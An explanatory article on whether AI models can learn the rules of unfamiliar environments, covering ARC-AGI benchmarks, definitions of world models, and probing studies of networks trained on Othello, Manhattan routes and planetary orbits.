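# Whether current AI models can build internal models of novel environments

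## What an internal model of an environment is

The question is whether an AI model can work out the rules of an unfamiliar setting without instructions and use them to predict and plan. In March 2026, the evidence suggested that frontier systems could not, because they scored below 1% on the unexplained puzzle games introduced in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). By September, there was evidence that a model could do this, at least in games of this kind. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games (those the foundation holds back for testing models) in a minimal test setup, and 99.9% in a setup that preserved the model's earlier reasoning.

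Most of the systems tested are large language models, neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text to generate more text. Their stored knowledge makes it hard to test whether they can build an internal model of a new environment, because they can appear to work out an answer they had already learned in training.

### States, actions and mechanisms

The *state* of an environment is everything about it at one moment that affects what happens next. In a board game, that means where the pieces are and whose turn it is. An *action* is something the player can do. An *observation* is what the player sees, which may be less than the whole state. A card player, for example, sees her own hand but not the other players' hands. The *transition function* takes a state and an action and gives the next state or, if chance is involved, the probability of each possible next state.

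A *world model* is a learner's representation of an environment's objects, rules and goals. It combines a guess at the transition function, which the learner uses to predict what an action will do, with a guess at what the player should try to achieve. People disagree about what the term covers. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) includes dynamics, rules, objects and causal relations. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines it more narrowly, as an approximation of the transition probabilities with a known limit on its error.

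Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recorded people thinking aloud as they played the ARC-AGI-3 games, and needed a form in which they could mark off what a player had understood so far. They write a world model as a list:

W = (m1, ..., mK)

Each m is a *mechanism*, one rule of the environment, and has a condition C and an effect E. When the condition holds for the current state x and action a, the effect sets new values for the particular variables V that the mechanism governs:

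if C(x, a) = 1, then x′[V] = E(x, a)

Here x′ is the next state and x′[V] is the part of it that this mechanism affects. In BP35, one of the games, pressing left moves the player one cell left if that cell is clear, and clicking a green support removes it. Each of these two mechanisms is local, and the transition comes from all the mechanisms acting together. Liu and colleagues count as a mechanism anything that could by itself change what a player predicts, does or risks, but not decoration. By that count, the 25 public games contain 354 mechanisms, about 14 per game.

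The learner can revise the list. On every turn it uses its current model and the history so far to choose an action, and it ends the turn with a new model, which may be the old one with a rule added or a condition corrected.

### A corridor, a door and a button

A simple example is a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4, with the player in cell 1. A shut door separates cell 3 from cell 4, and there is an unlabeled button on the wall. The player can move left or right, and can click the button from any cell. The player hasn't been told the goal but guesses that it has to reach cell 4, which looks like an exit. The state has two variables, the player's cell and whether the door is open.

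The player clicks, and the door opens. Two rules fit this. Either a click opens the door for good, or a click opens it for one further action and then it shuts. As mechanisms:

- m1: if the action is left or right and nothing blocks the way, the player moves one cell in that direction.
- m2: if the action is a click, the door becomes open.
- m3: if the action is anything other than a click, the door becomes shut.

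A player who believes that the door stays open holds W = (m1, m2). One who believes that it shuts again holds W = (m1, m2, m3). Whatever no mechanism touches stays as it was, and all effects follow from the state before the action, so the player can pass through the door on the very move that shuts it. (So far m1 is only an assumption. The player has not yet taken a step.)

What should the player do next? It depends on where the two models disagree.

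| Next action | If the door stays open | If it shuts after one action | Separates the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click again | Cell 1, door open | Cell 1, door open | No |
| Left, into the wall | Cell 1, door open | Cell 1, door shut | Yes, with no progress |
| Right | Cell 2, door open | Cell 2, door shut | Yes, and one cell nearer |

Going right is the obvious choice, since the player has to go that way anyway. Suppose the door shuts as the player arrives in cell 2. The two-rule model cannot produce that observation, and adding m3 fixes this. The plan also changes from "right, right" to "right, click, right", with the click made when the player is standing at the door. A player who missed the door shutting would walk to cell 3 and then into the closed door.

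Other rules still fit the observations. For example, the door may shut only when the player changes cells, and stay open if the player bumps into a wall. The player would have to walk back to cell 1 to test this, which is pointless because the plan is the same under either rule.

Ying and colleagues regard this choice of informative actions as central to how people learn so much from so little experience. They draw on an account from developmental psychology in which children act in ways that distinguish between competing hypotheses. In ARC-AGI-3, each experiment uses up an action, and the score depends on how few actions the player takes, as Rodionov points out in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026). Rodionov also invokes Occam's razor, the principle that when many hypotheses fit a short history, the simpler ones are more likely to hold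 beyond it. This is a sensible starting point, but in the corridor the simpler model was wrong. After the first click, both models matched everything the player had seen. A mismatch with past observations shows that something in a model is wrong, but a match never shows that the model will be right about untried situations.

### What counts as novel

An environment is *novel* for a model if its rules did not appear in the model's training and nobody tells the model what they are. A harder level of a familiar game is not novel, and neither is the same game with stronger gravity. Ying and colleagues require that the rules, object properties or objectives be unknown at the start, stay hidden or change during play.

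*ARC-AGI-3* compares pairs of its games by checking whether one program, at most half as long as two separate solvers combined, could solve both. If each game needs a 300-line solver, and one program of 300 lines or fewer can solve both, the games are probably too alike. The games are also designed not to resemble existing video games, and they exclude letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They rely only on *core knowledge priors*, the assumptions people have without schooling: that objects persist and collide, that some things fall, and that some things pursue goals.

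The games therefore combine rules in new ways but use deliberately familiar building blocks. The program test also compares games only with one another, so it cannot establish what was in a particular language model's training data. People and models can both bring useful analogies to a game; one person recorded by Liu and colleagues took an object for a Mario-style pipe.

### Knowledge from training and knowledge from the spot

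A language model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. Any general knowledge they encode about doors and buttons comes from training, but the model has to learn that this button opens this door for one action while it is in the corridor.

Ying and colleagues make the same division for people. Someone's mental map of New York is an *instance* world model, good for one place. Their grasp of everyday physics is an *abstract* world model, and it comes along when they move to another city. Abstract models make some instance models more plausible than others before any evidence arrives, and observations then do the rest:

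P(Ω | e) ∝ P(e | Ω1) × P(Ω1 | Ω2) × ...

Ω1 is the instance model, Ω2 and above are the abstract models, and e is what the learner has observed. In the corridor, general experience that doors stay as one leaves them gives the stays-open model a higher prior probability, P(Ω1 | Ω2). When the door then shuts, the stays-open model's posterior probability falls to zero, however high its prior was, because it assigns that observation a probability of zero.

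The distinction between what a system has learned in its weights and what it works out on the spot is not always clear. Some entrants in ARC Prize's earlier competitions used test-time training, which keeps adjusting the weights while the system works on the test puzzles. The distinction is clearer for the agent in Frieder (2026), *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*. No weights change in response to the test games, and everything the agent learns about a game goes into its context or its own files, where it records confirmed rules, hypotheses it has ruled out and scripts worth reusing.

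An internal model built on the spot can be stored in three places. One is the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Nobody can read these directly, so researchers train a second, simpler tool to decode them. Another is written notes. GPT-6 Astra kept terse notes in ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize reproduces one entry, "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the player's position, what it is carrying (nothing) and which way it faces.

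The remaining place to keep an internal model is in code. In Rodionov's *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), the agent writes a Python program that simulates the game. A helper program runs a proposed plan in both the simulation and the real game, compares the frames after each step, and stops at the first difference. In the corridor example, it would have stopped when the door shut. Code also has drawbacks, since keeping a simulator up to date takes time and reasoning, and planning in an inaccurate one gives the agent precise but wrong plans.

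### The software around the model

A language model only receives input and produces output. The *harness* is the software that gives it observations, carries out the actions it chooses and selects which parts of its history it sees. This selection matters because the model works from its *context window*, which Anthropic's *Context windows* describes as all the text a model can refer to when generating a response, a kind of working memory separate from the training data.

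Many current models write out private reasoning before each action. With *retained reasoning*, the harness keeps that reasoning available on later turns. Without it, the model has the moves it made and perhaps a short note on each, but has to reconstruct why it made them. A long game also outgrows the context window. The harness can then delete the oldest part of the history (*truncation*) or use *compaction*, which Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes as replacing older turns with a summary. If truncation deletes the one frame in which the corridor door shut, the model could go back to predicting that the door stays open.

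In mid-2026, the official ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, as OpenAI described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Under its current testing policy, ARC Prize may report results from two setups, which it labels separately. The *Standard harness* is the same for every provider and lets a model carry forward only the visible notes it keeps. The *Provider Adapter* lets a model use its provider's features, such as retained reasoning and compaction.

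### When a model is usable

A network can contain a map of an environment and still be unable to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) placed unrelated words on a hidden grid and gave language models the sequence of words visited by a long random walk across it. As the walk went on, words that were neighbours on the grid came to have similar activations, so the network had in effect formed the map. The researchers then showed a few examples of a rule such as "two cells down" and asked for the answer for a new word. Small open models reached roughly 40% accuracy on a four-by-four grid and did worse on most other layouts. Lepori and colleagues call a representation *inert* if it can be decoded but plays no part in the response, and *deployable* if it does play a part. Two 2025 models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did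 better when the words lay along a line but much worse on grids. Gemini answered almost perfectly when the prompt gave the grid's coordinates, so its difficulty was not with the rule itself.

Worked examples can narrow this gap without improving the model's internal map. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) placed up to 32 worked examples from other word grids before the same kind of question. Accuracy rose in all the small Qwen3 models they examined most closely, although the map was no easier to decode from the activations than before. Erasing the map reduced performance relatively more when the examples were present, which suggests that the models had begun to rely on it.

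Whether a model is usable therefore has to be judged by what the learner can do with it. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) let a learner explore freely, then test whether it can predict, detect a changed rule, and plan. All three tests can be applied to the corridor. To test prediction, a tester can cover the door after a click and two steps and ask whether it is open. To test detection, the tester can alter the button so that the door stays open for two actions, and see whether and when the player notices. To test planning, the tester can move the exit and ask for a new route.

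Reaching cell 4 would be much weaker evidence of an internal model. A player who understands nothing can get there in six actions by alternating click and right, whichever rule is true. Counting actions helps, because a player who knew from the start that the door shuts again would need only four, but a player who had memorised the solution would also need four. *ARC-AGI-3* accepts that random play sometimes completes a game's opening level, and checks that up to a million random steps don't complete later levels. This check rules out luck but not memory, so the most important tests use games the model cannot have seen.

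Success does become better evidence as the range of goals widens. Richens and colleagues proved a theorem about agents that can handle many different goals in one environment, each a chain of up to n sub-goals, with a failure rate of at most δ relative to the best possible agent. By offering such an agent either-or goals and watching which option it goes for, one can recover the probability P of any transition with an error of at most

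√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an even chance (P = 0.5) and a perfect agent (δ = 0), the limit on the error is 0.5 with chains of three sub-goals, which gives no information, and 0.1 with chains of 51. An agent that is good at long chains must therefore have the environment's rules encoded in its behaviour, whatever its design. The paper also proves that when all of an agent's goals must come true on the very next step, even perfect performance reveals nothing about the probabilities. The proof for long chains assumes that the agent sees the whole state and that every state can be reached from every other. Many games violate the second assumption because some moves cannot be undone. The proof also requires competence across many goals in the same environment, and a corridor with one exit poses only one.

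## 2019 to 2025: puzzles that show the rule by example

For years, the best-known test of AI on unfamiliar rules covered working out the rules but not exploring an environment to discover them. That test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later renamed ARC-AGI-1), is a set of grid puzzles that François Chollet, then at Google, published in 2019. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver has to work out from a few examples.

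### Skill, and how efficiently a system learns it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine, because developers can produce any amount of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system turns its knowledge and experience into new skills.

The formal version rests on *algorithmic complexity*. H(s) is the length of the shortest program that outputs s, and H(s | t) is the length of the shortest program that produces s from t. For a given task, let Sol be the shortest program that does well enough on the final test, Train the shortest program that does perfectly in practice, and IS the system before any practice. Chollet then defines three quantities:

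- Priors, P = (H(Sol) − H(Sol | IS)) / H(Sol), the share of the solution that the system starts with.
- Experience, E, the relevant new information that the system receives during practice, added up step by step and also divided by H(Sol).
- Generalization difficulty, GD = H(Sol | Train, IS) / H(Sol), the share of the solution still missing when one has both the starting system and the perfect practice program.

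The intelligence of a system over a range of tasks is then

I = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ Pr(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

where θ is the skill required, ω is the value placed on the task, and the sum runs over every course of practice C that gets the system to that skill, weighted by its probability. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with GD = 0.6, and both start with P = 0.1. If one needs E = 0.2 and the other E = 0.5, the fraction is 0.6/0.3 = 2 for the first and 0.6/0.6 = 1 for the second. The faster learner gets twice the credit for the same result.

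The formula includes GD because the simplest program that fits past data may predict new cases badly. In Chollet's example, a learner sees the point −0.75 labeled false and the point 0.15 labeled true. "True if x is above zero" fits both, but the next point, −0.1, is also true. A longer program that stores the points and copies the label of the nearest one labels −0.1 correctly. The simpler model of the corridor door failed in the same way.

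No program can compute H in general, so nobody can calculate a system's score from this formula. ARC approximates the idea by giving few examples per puzzle, assuming only core knowledge priors, and testing systems on puzzles that their developers have not seen.

### Working out one rule

ARC tasks have an average of 3.3 worked examples, each pairing an input grid with an output grid. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell is one of ten colors. The solver gets a new input grid and has to produce its output grid, with the right size and every cell correct. Chollet allowed three attempts, but the later competitions allow two.

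ARC-AGI-1 task a85d4709 uses three-by-three grids with one gray cell in each row. The grids below follow its rule, with colors chosen for illustration. A # is gray, a dot is empty, and the letters stand for red, yellow and green.

```
Example 1             Example 2             Test
. . #     G G G       # . .     R R R       . . #     ? ? ?
. # .  →  Y Y Y       . # .  →  Y Y Y       # . .  →  ? ? ?
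# . .     R R R       # . .     R R R       . # .     ? ? ?
```

At least two rules fit the first example. The color could depend on the row's height in the grid, with green at the top and red at the bottom, or on where the gray cell sits within its row. The second example rules out the height rule because its top row is red. The color must therefore depend on the gray cell's position, with red for left, yellow for middle and green for right. The answer to the test is a green row, a red row and a yellow row.

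The solver eliminated hypotheses here as in the corridor, but the puzzle's author had already chosen the informative example, so the solver only had to notice it.

The examples still don't fully determine the rule. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) compares two programs that other researchers wrote to generate more examples of this task. One keeps the grids at three by three. The other allows wider grids, divides each row into three regions, and colors the row by the region that holds the odd cell. Both fit every original example, but a solver would have little reason to guess the second. Across the 400 training tasks, programs written by language models reproduced the rule on these broader versions only about 3% of the time. The "correct" rule is the one the task's author had in mind, so an ARC score partly measures whether a system guesses as people do.

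### What moved the scores

In 2019 Chollet thought that no existing machine-learning technique could tackle ARC, and he suggested *program search* instead. In this method, a developer writes a small language of grid operations, and a computer generates programs in it and keeps those that turn every example input into its output. The winner of the 2020 competition on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, worked roughly this way and solved about 20% of the private tasks. The method is limited by the number of possible programs, which grows quickly with their length. With 100 operations, there are 100 one-step programs and 100 million four-step ones.

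The next big gain came from test-time training, which trains a model on each puzzle's worked examples. The ARChitects won the 2024 contest with this method, scoring 53.5% on the private set. The best score by any entry rose from 33% to 55.5% during that contest, according to ARC Prize (2024). The approach can work with very little prior knowledge. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes CompressARC, a network with just 76,000 parameters that starts from random weights and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set.

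Reasoning models came next. They write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private set, and 87.5% with far more computation. Chollet and colleagues interpret a chain of reasoning as a program in ordinary language, which the model can check and rewrite as it goes. On one ARC-AGI-1 task, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens (word fragments) for reasoning, and Google's more thorough Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000.

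ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, kept the format and made the rules harder to find. Two to ten members of the public attempted each task, and the foundation kept only tasks that at least two of them solved. Commercial models receive the 120 semi-private tasks through their providers' APIs, so some of those tasks could leak. Another 120 private tasks are used only in the competition. o3 scored about 3% on the semi-private tasks.

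| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 set and setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | o3 | Semi-private, model alone | about 3% |
| November 2025 | NVARC, the contest winner | Private, offline | 24.03% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | Semi-private, model alone | 45% |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | Semi-private | 54% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Semi-private, model alone | 92.5% |
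| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private, model alone | 95.8% |
| December 2026 | Fields Model, the contest winner | Private, offline | 91.25% |

Part of the rise in 2025 came from software around the models. The company Poetiq built a harness that repeatedly checks and revises a model's solution, and Chollet and colleagues report that it raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%. The cost per task rose from $0.81 to $31, still less than half the $77.16 that TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) gives for Deep Think, which scored 45%. Newer models scored much higher on their own. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

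The ARC Prize competition is a separate, stricter track. It allows no internet access during evaluation, which excludes models such as GPT and Claude, and entrants must publish their code. The Grand Prize target was 85% on the private tasks. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the foundation announced on December 4, 2026, that four teams had passed it, led by Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model with 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports the result and calls it the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. This score can't be ranked against GPT-6.2 Astra's because the tasks and hardware differ, but leaked test tasks are a much less likely explanation for the Fields Model's score.

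Another high-ranking entry reflects the return of offline systems to program search. Frieder compressed an open language model with 176 billion parameters to run on four modest graphics processors. Several agents independently write and test programs for a puzzle, and another agent inspects and revises their answers. The system scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. Because the model proposes plausible programs, the system doesn't have to try millions of combinations blindly. Search without any neural network still works to a degree. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger used it in 2026 to solve 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks, with 30 seconds of processor time per task.

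### What a correct grid is evidence of

These scores measure accuracy, whereas Chollet's definition is about how much knowledge and practice a system needed to reach that accuracy. The difference matters because models have had practice. Beger and colleagues note that OpenAI reportedly trained o3 on ARC-AGI-1's training tasks, and that Anthropic reportedly did the same with Claude Opus 4.6. The rules allow this, since Chollet published those tasks for developers to use. But he also wanted a test for which nobody could generate practice data at will, and NVARC relied heavily on synthetic puzzles to win in 2025.

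Gemini 3's reasoning provided more direct evidence of exposure to ARC data. ARC Prize gives models the grids as bare numbers, with a prompt that mentions neither ARC nor colors. Yet Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, matching the colors that ARC's own display uses for those numbers. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the model's training data included plenty of ARC data.

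Knowing the color code does not solve a puzzle or show that the model had seen the test tasks. The concern is that if the public and hidden puzzles are similar enough, a model that has absorbed the public ones can do well on the hidden ones even if it handles unfamiliar rules less well than its score suggests. Chollet and colleagues believe this is happening with both versions of ARC, but say they cannot measure how much it helps. It seems unlikely to account for most of a score above 90%, because the solver still has to find the logic of each task.

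A right answer can also come from the wrong rule. To investigate this, Beger, Mitchell and others used ConceptARC, a set of ARC-like puzzles built around simple concepts, and examined the rules that models stated as well as the grids they produced. In *PotARCin*, Beger and colleagues summarize the finding that models sometimes relied on unintended shortcuts, and sometimes identified a plausible rule but failed to apply it. Accuracy alone can therefore overstate or understate how well a model infers rules.

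*PotARCin* tests whether a model can reuse a rule after inferring it. For each of the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, the model had to do five things besides solving the usual test grid:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether each of five new input-output pairs follows it
- invent a new pair
- repair a broken pair
- work backward from an output to a possible input

Five models from before autumn 2026, mostly at low reasoning effort, solved between 63% and 89% of the ordinary test grids, but passed all five further tests on only 21% to 58% of tasks. Kimi K2.5 did worst on the ordinary grids, at 63.4%, but passed all five further tests on 38.6% of tasks, more than MiniMax M2.5, at 20.6%.

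Some of these failures come from unreliability rather than a failure to understand the rule. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 tasks in one run and 188 in another, but it passed only 146 tasks in both runs. Beger and colleagues also retested GPT-5.4 on 20 tasks that it had passed in full. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when asked five different questions, and in 20.2% when asked the same kind of question five times. Asking different kinds of questions reveals more errors, but most of the effect comes from asking more often.

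They also report that when a model had written a correct program but got another question wrong, the wrong answer agreed with the program only 21.1% of the time. A low rate is almost guaranteed, since a correct program disagrees with nearly any wrong answer. It is more interesting that a model able to write the rule correctly made such mistakes at all. Each question came in a new context window, so the model had to infer the rule again each time and could not see the program it had written.

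The results were worse on 50 new puzzles that the researchers made by hand. No model passed all five tests on more than 8% of these puzzles. The models were particularly bad at rejecting wrong outputs that people had made, accepting between 47% and 71% of them. However, the researchers only checked that at least one of two or three colleagues could solve each ordinary test grid. Nobody measured how people do on all five tests, so it is unclear how far 8% is below human performance. Because the models used low reasoning effort, the results are also weak evidence about what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

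### What the solver never has to do

Even perfect reuse of a rule would leave out much of what the corridor player did. A static puzzle contains all the evidence the solver will get, so a solver who wonders what happens when a row has two gray cells cannot try it, and gets no credit for realizing that it would be worth trying. The goal is always to produce the output grid, so the solver doesn't need to discover what counts as success. The solver's actions also change nothing in the puzzle, so the solver learns only that a wrong attempt was wrong, whereas the corridor player saw the door shut and could tell which part of the model to repair.

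Chollet listed much of this as a weakness in 2019, and suggested letting the solver ask for new test inputs, propose answers and get feedback until it was reliably right. Its score would be the amount of feedback it needed, which is much closer to the formal definition than the percentage of puzzles solved. On its *Leaderboard*, ARC Prize now describes the first two versions of the benchmark as tests of "passive fluid intelligence". Doing well on them did not guarantee doing well at the active kind. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.78% on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3, where the harness discarded its reasoning after every action.

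## 2022 to 2025: looking for world models inside networks

A score on a puzzle or game doesn't show how a network reached its answers, so from 2022 researchers examined networks' activations to try to find out. They mostly used small networks trained from scratch on a single domain, such as a board game or a street map, because they then knew the true state at every step. These networks learned their rules from a huge number of examples, so they can show whether learning to predict produces a world model, but not whether a network can build one as it encounters a new environment.

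### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network on transcripts of Othello games. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes color. The network received each game only as a list of squares, such as C5 or E3, without the rules, the layout of the board or the colors of the discs.

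After the network trained on 20 million random games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorization can't explain this, because when Li and colleagues trained another network on data with no games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, its error rate was still 0.02%.

To see whether the network kept track of the board, they used *probes*. A probe is a small classifier that takes the activations from one layer of a network (one stage of its computation) and tries to read off a fact about the state, in this case whether a square is black, white or empty. Researchers train it on positions where they know the answer and test it on others. The simplest kind is linear:

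p(x) = softmax(Wx)

Here x is the list of activations, W is a table of learned weights, and softmax turns the weighted sums into probabilities. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong, while probes with an extra nonlinear step got 1.7% wrong at the best layer.

A probe's accuracy can be misleading, because a powerful probe might compute the board from traces of the moves. Li and colleagues therefore trained the same probes on a network with random weights, and the error stayed above 25%. Most of the information the probes extracted from the trained network must have come from what that network had learned.

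The failure of the linear probes was misleading too. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that a linear probe works if it is trained to classify pieces as "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white, because the network represents the board from the point of view of the player to move.

A network may also contain information that it never uses. Testing for use requires an *intervention*, in which researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes accordingly. Li and colleagues picked a square, decided what it should contain instead, and adjusted the activations until the probe reported the altered board:

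x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

L measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board, and α is the size of the step. They repeated the edit at each later layer, because otherwise the network partly restored the original disc from information they had not edited. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The network made an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both missing and illegal moves. It would have made 2.68 if its predictions had not changed. On boards that no legal game can produce, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. The network had never seen a game lead to such a board, so it must have been working out legal moves from its representation of the discs.

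The result held up in larger networks. Yuan and Søgaard (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025) trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. This shows that the networks represent the state of the game, but it doesn't directly show that they have the other half of a world model, the rule for how an action changes the state.

### A taxi driver who loses her place

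A model's ability to make legal moves in a game is weak evidence that it has a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Connect 4 board whose columns each hold 1,000 discs. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

They proposed two stricter tests based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about systems with finitely many states. It implies that for any two different states, some sequence of moves, perhaps a long one, is possible from one but not the other. The *compression* test takes two routes to the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The *distinction* test takes routes to two different states and checks whether the network identifies the continuations that are possible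 from only one of them.

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to networks trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, mapped as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes with some noise, and one from random walks. All three predicted a legal next turn almost 100% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes also found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and destination. The last column below gives the share of routes that stayed valid when the researchers gave each turn a 10% chance of being replaced with the legal turn the network ranked lowest.

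| Training routes | Compression (1 is perfect) | Distinction, recall (1 is perfect) | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 6% |
| Noisy shortest | 0.05 | 0.24 | 4% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

Even the random-walk network failed the compression test for half the states, and with detours at 75% of turns, only 51% of its routes were valid. When the researchers tried to draw the street map implied by its routes, the result had streets running in impossible directions and passing over one another. Correct routes with random errors added at the network's error rate produced a map much closer to the real one. The researchers concluded that the network had not recovered the street map.

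For the random-walk network, this conclusion was probably wrong. A driver with a perfect map who loses her place will also take turns that make no sense on it. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same network and found a good map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could detect at least 90% of the taxi's visits from the activations. They also changed the encoded position to a different intersection one move from the destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network then usually chose the correct turn from the new position. Most importantly, a probe given the current state and a move correctly predicted the next intersection for 89.2% of legal moves at intersections left out of the probe's training. This is evidence of the transition function, which the Othello probes had not tested.

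The network went wrong because its codes for different intersections overlap. Most of the variation among its 4,516 codes fits into 244 dimensions. Late in a long ride, with the destination still far away, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the signal for a wrong one can become stronger. Such situations made up 0.1% of steps in training-like rides but 5.4% in the rides used to draw the map. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. The compression score is still well below 1, so the repair fixed only part of the problem. But a pair of routes can fail the compression test even when the network represents their shared intersection correctly. The researchers examined 146 pairs, and the activations gave the correct intersection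 at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed.

The original conclusion does hold for the other two networks. By the same measure, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably decode only 12.7% of intersections from the shortest-route network and 17.1% from the noisy one. Both networks encoded the direction of the destination but little of the map. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello, where a network trained on random games did well on both tests and one trained on championship games did badly. Efficient expert play seems to be poor training data for learning how an environment works, because it leaves so much of the environment unvisited.

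### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A world model that a network learns from one task should also help it with others. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), using a network of 109 million parameters trained on planets' positions in 10 million simulated solar systems. The network predicted orbits in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999.

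The researchers then *fine-tuned* the network, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law gives this force as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the star and the planet, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. A learner that has few examples must fill the gaps with its own assumptions. If the network already described orbits in terms of masses and distances, it should have found this law easy to learn.

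Given 1% of the true forces for our solar system, the model predicted the rest badly. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and used software to search for the formula that best matched its predictions. They got a different wrong formula for each of five samples. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. They also tested a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities and predicted from the most similar known cases. Its predictions led to the correct law every time.

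The fine-tuning data included two true force values from every test orbit. The masses are constant within an orbit, so the network only had to work out how force changes with distance. This answers the possible objection that the task was unfair because a light planet's mass barely affects its orbit and so could not have been inferred from positions.

A better objection is that predicting orbits doesn't require knowing about forces. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. The network may have learned something like Kepler's rules, which would count as a world model by the narrow definition, since the network predicts the next state very well. The experiment shows that this model helped little with a closely related question.

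The Othello networks in the same study had a similar weakness. Vafa and colleagues assigned random labels to boards and fine-tuned networks on a few examples. A network that generalizes based on the board should give the same label to two sequences of moves that lead to the same board. On this measure, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) scored 0.70 after training on Othello and 0.71 without it. Yet the same training raised its accuracy at predicting which color had more discs from 75% to 96%. The network had useful information about the board but did not automatically use it to generalize.

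Instead, the networks tended to treat different boards as alike if they allowed the same next moves. This looks like a shortcut, but it may have a benefit. Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the taxi network, where confusing two intersections is often harmless because the same turns are legal at both.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received the 450 positions of a planet and ten of the force values, with no hint that the values were forces. Newton's law surely appeared many times in their training data, but most of their predictions were poor, so a model can learn a law and still not recognize a situation where it applies.

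### A map built from the prompt

To learn a new environment on the spot, a network must form a model of it while the network's weights stay fixed. In a 2025 *ICLR* paper, Park, Lee and colleagues found signs of this in Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. They devised the task that Lepori and colleagues later used, in which a model reads the words visited by a random walk across a hidden grid. They averaged the model's activations for each word over the latest stretch of text, then plotted these averages along the two directions in which the averages varied most. As the walk got longer, the plotted points came to form a grid.

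To measure this, the researchers used the *Dirichlet energy*:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbors on the hidden grid and 0 otherwise, and hᵢ is the average activation for word i. The energy is low when neighbors have similar activations. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's next-word predictions began to improve rapidly.

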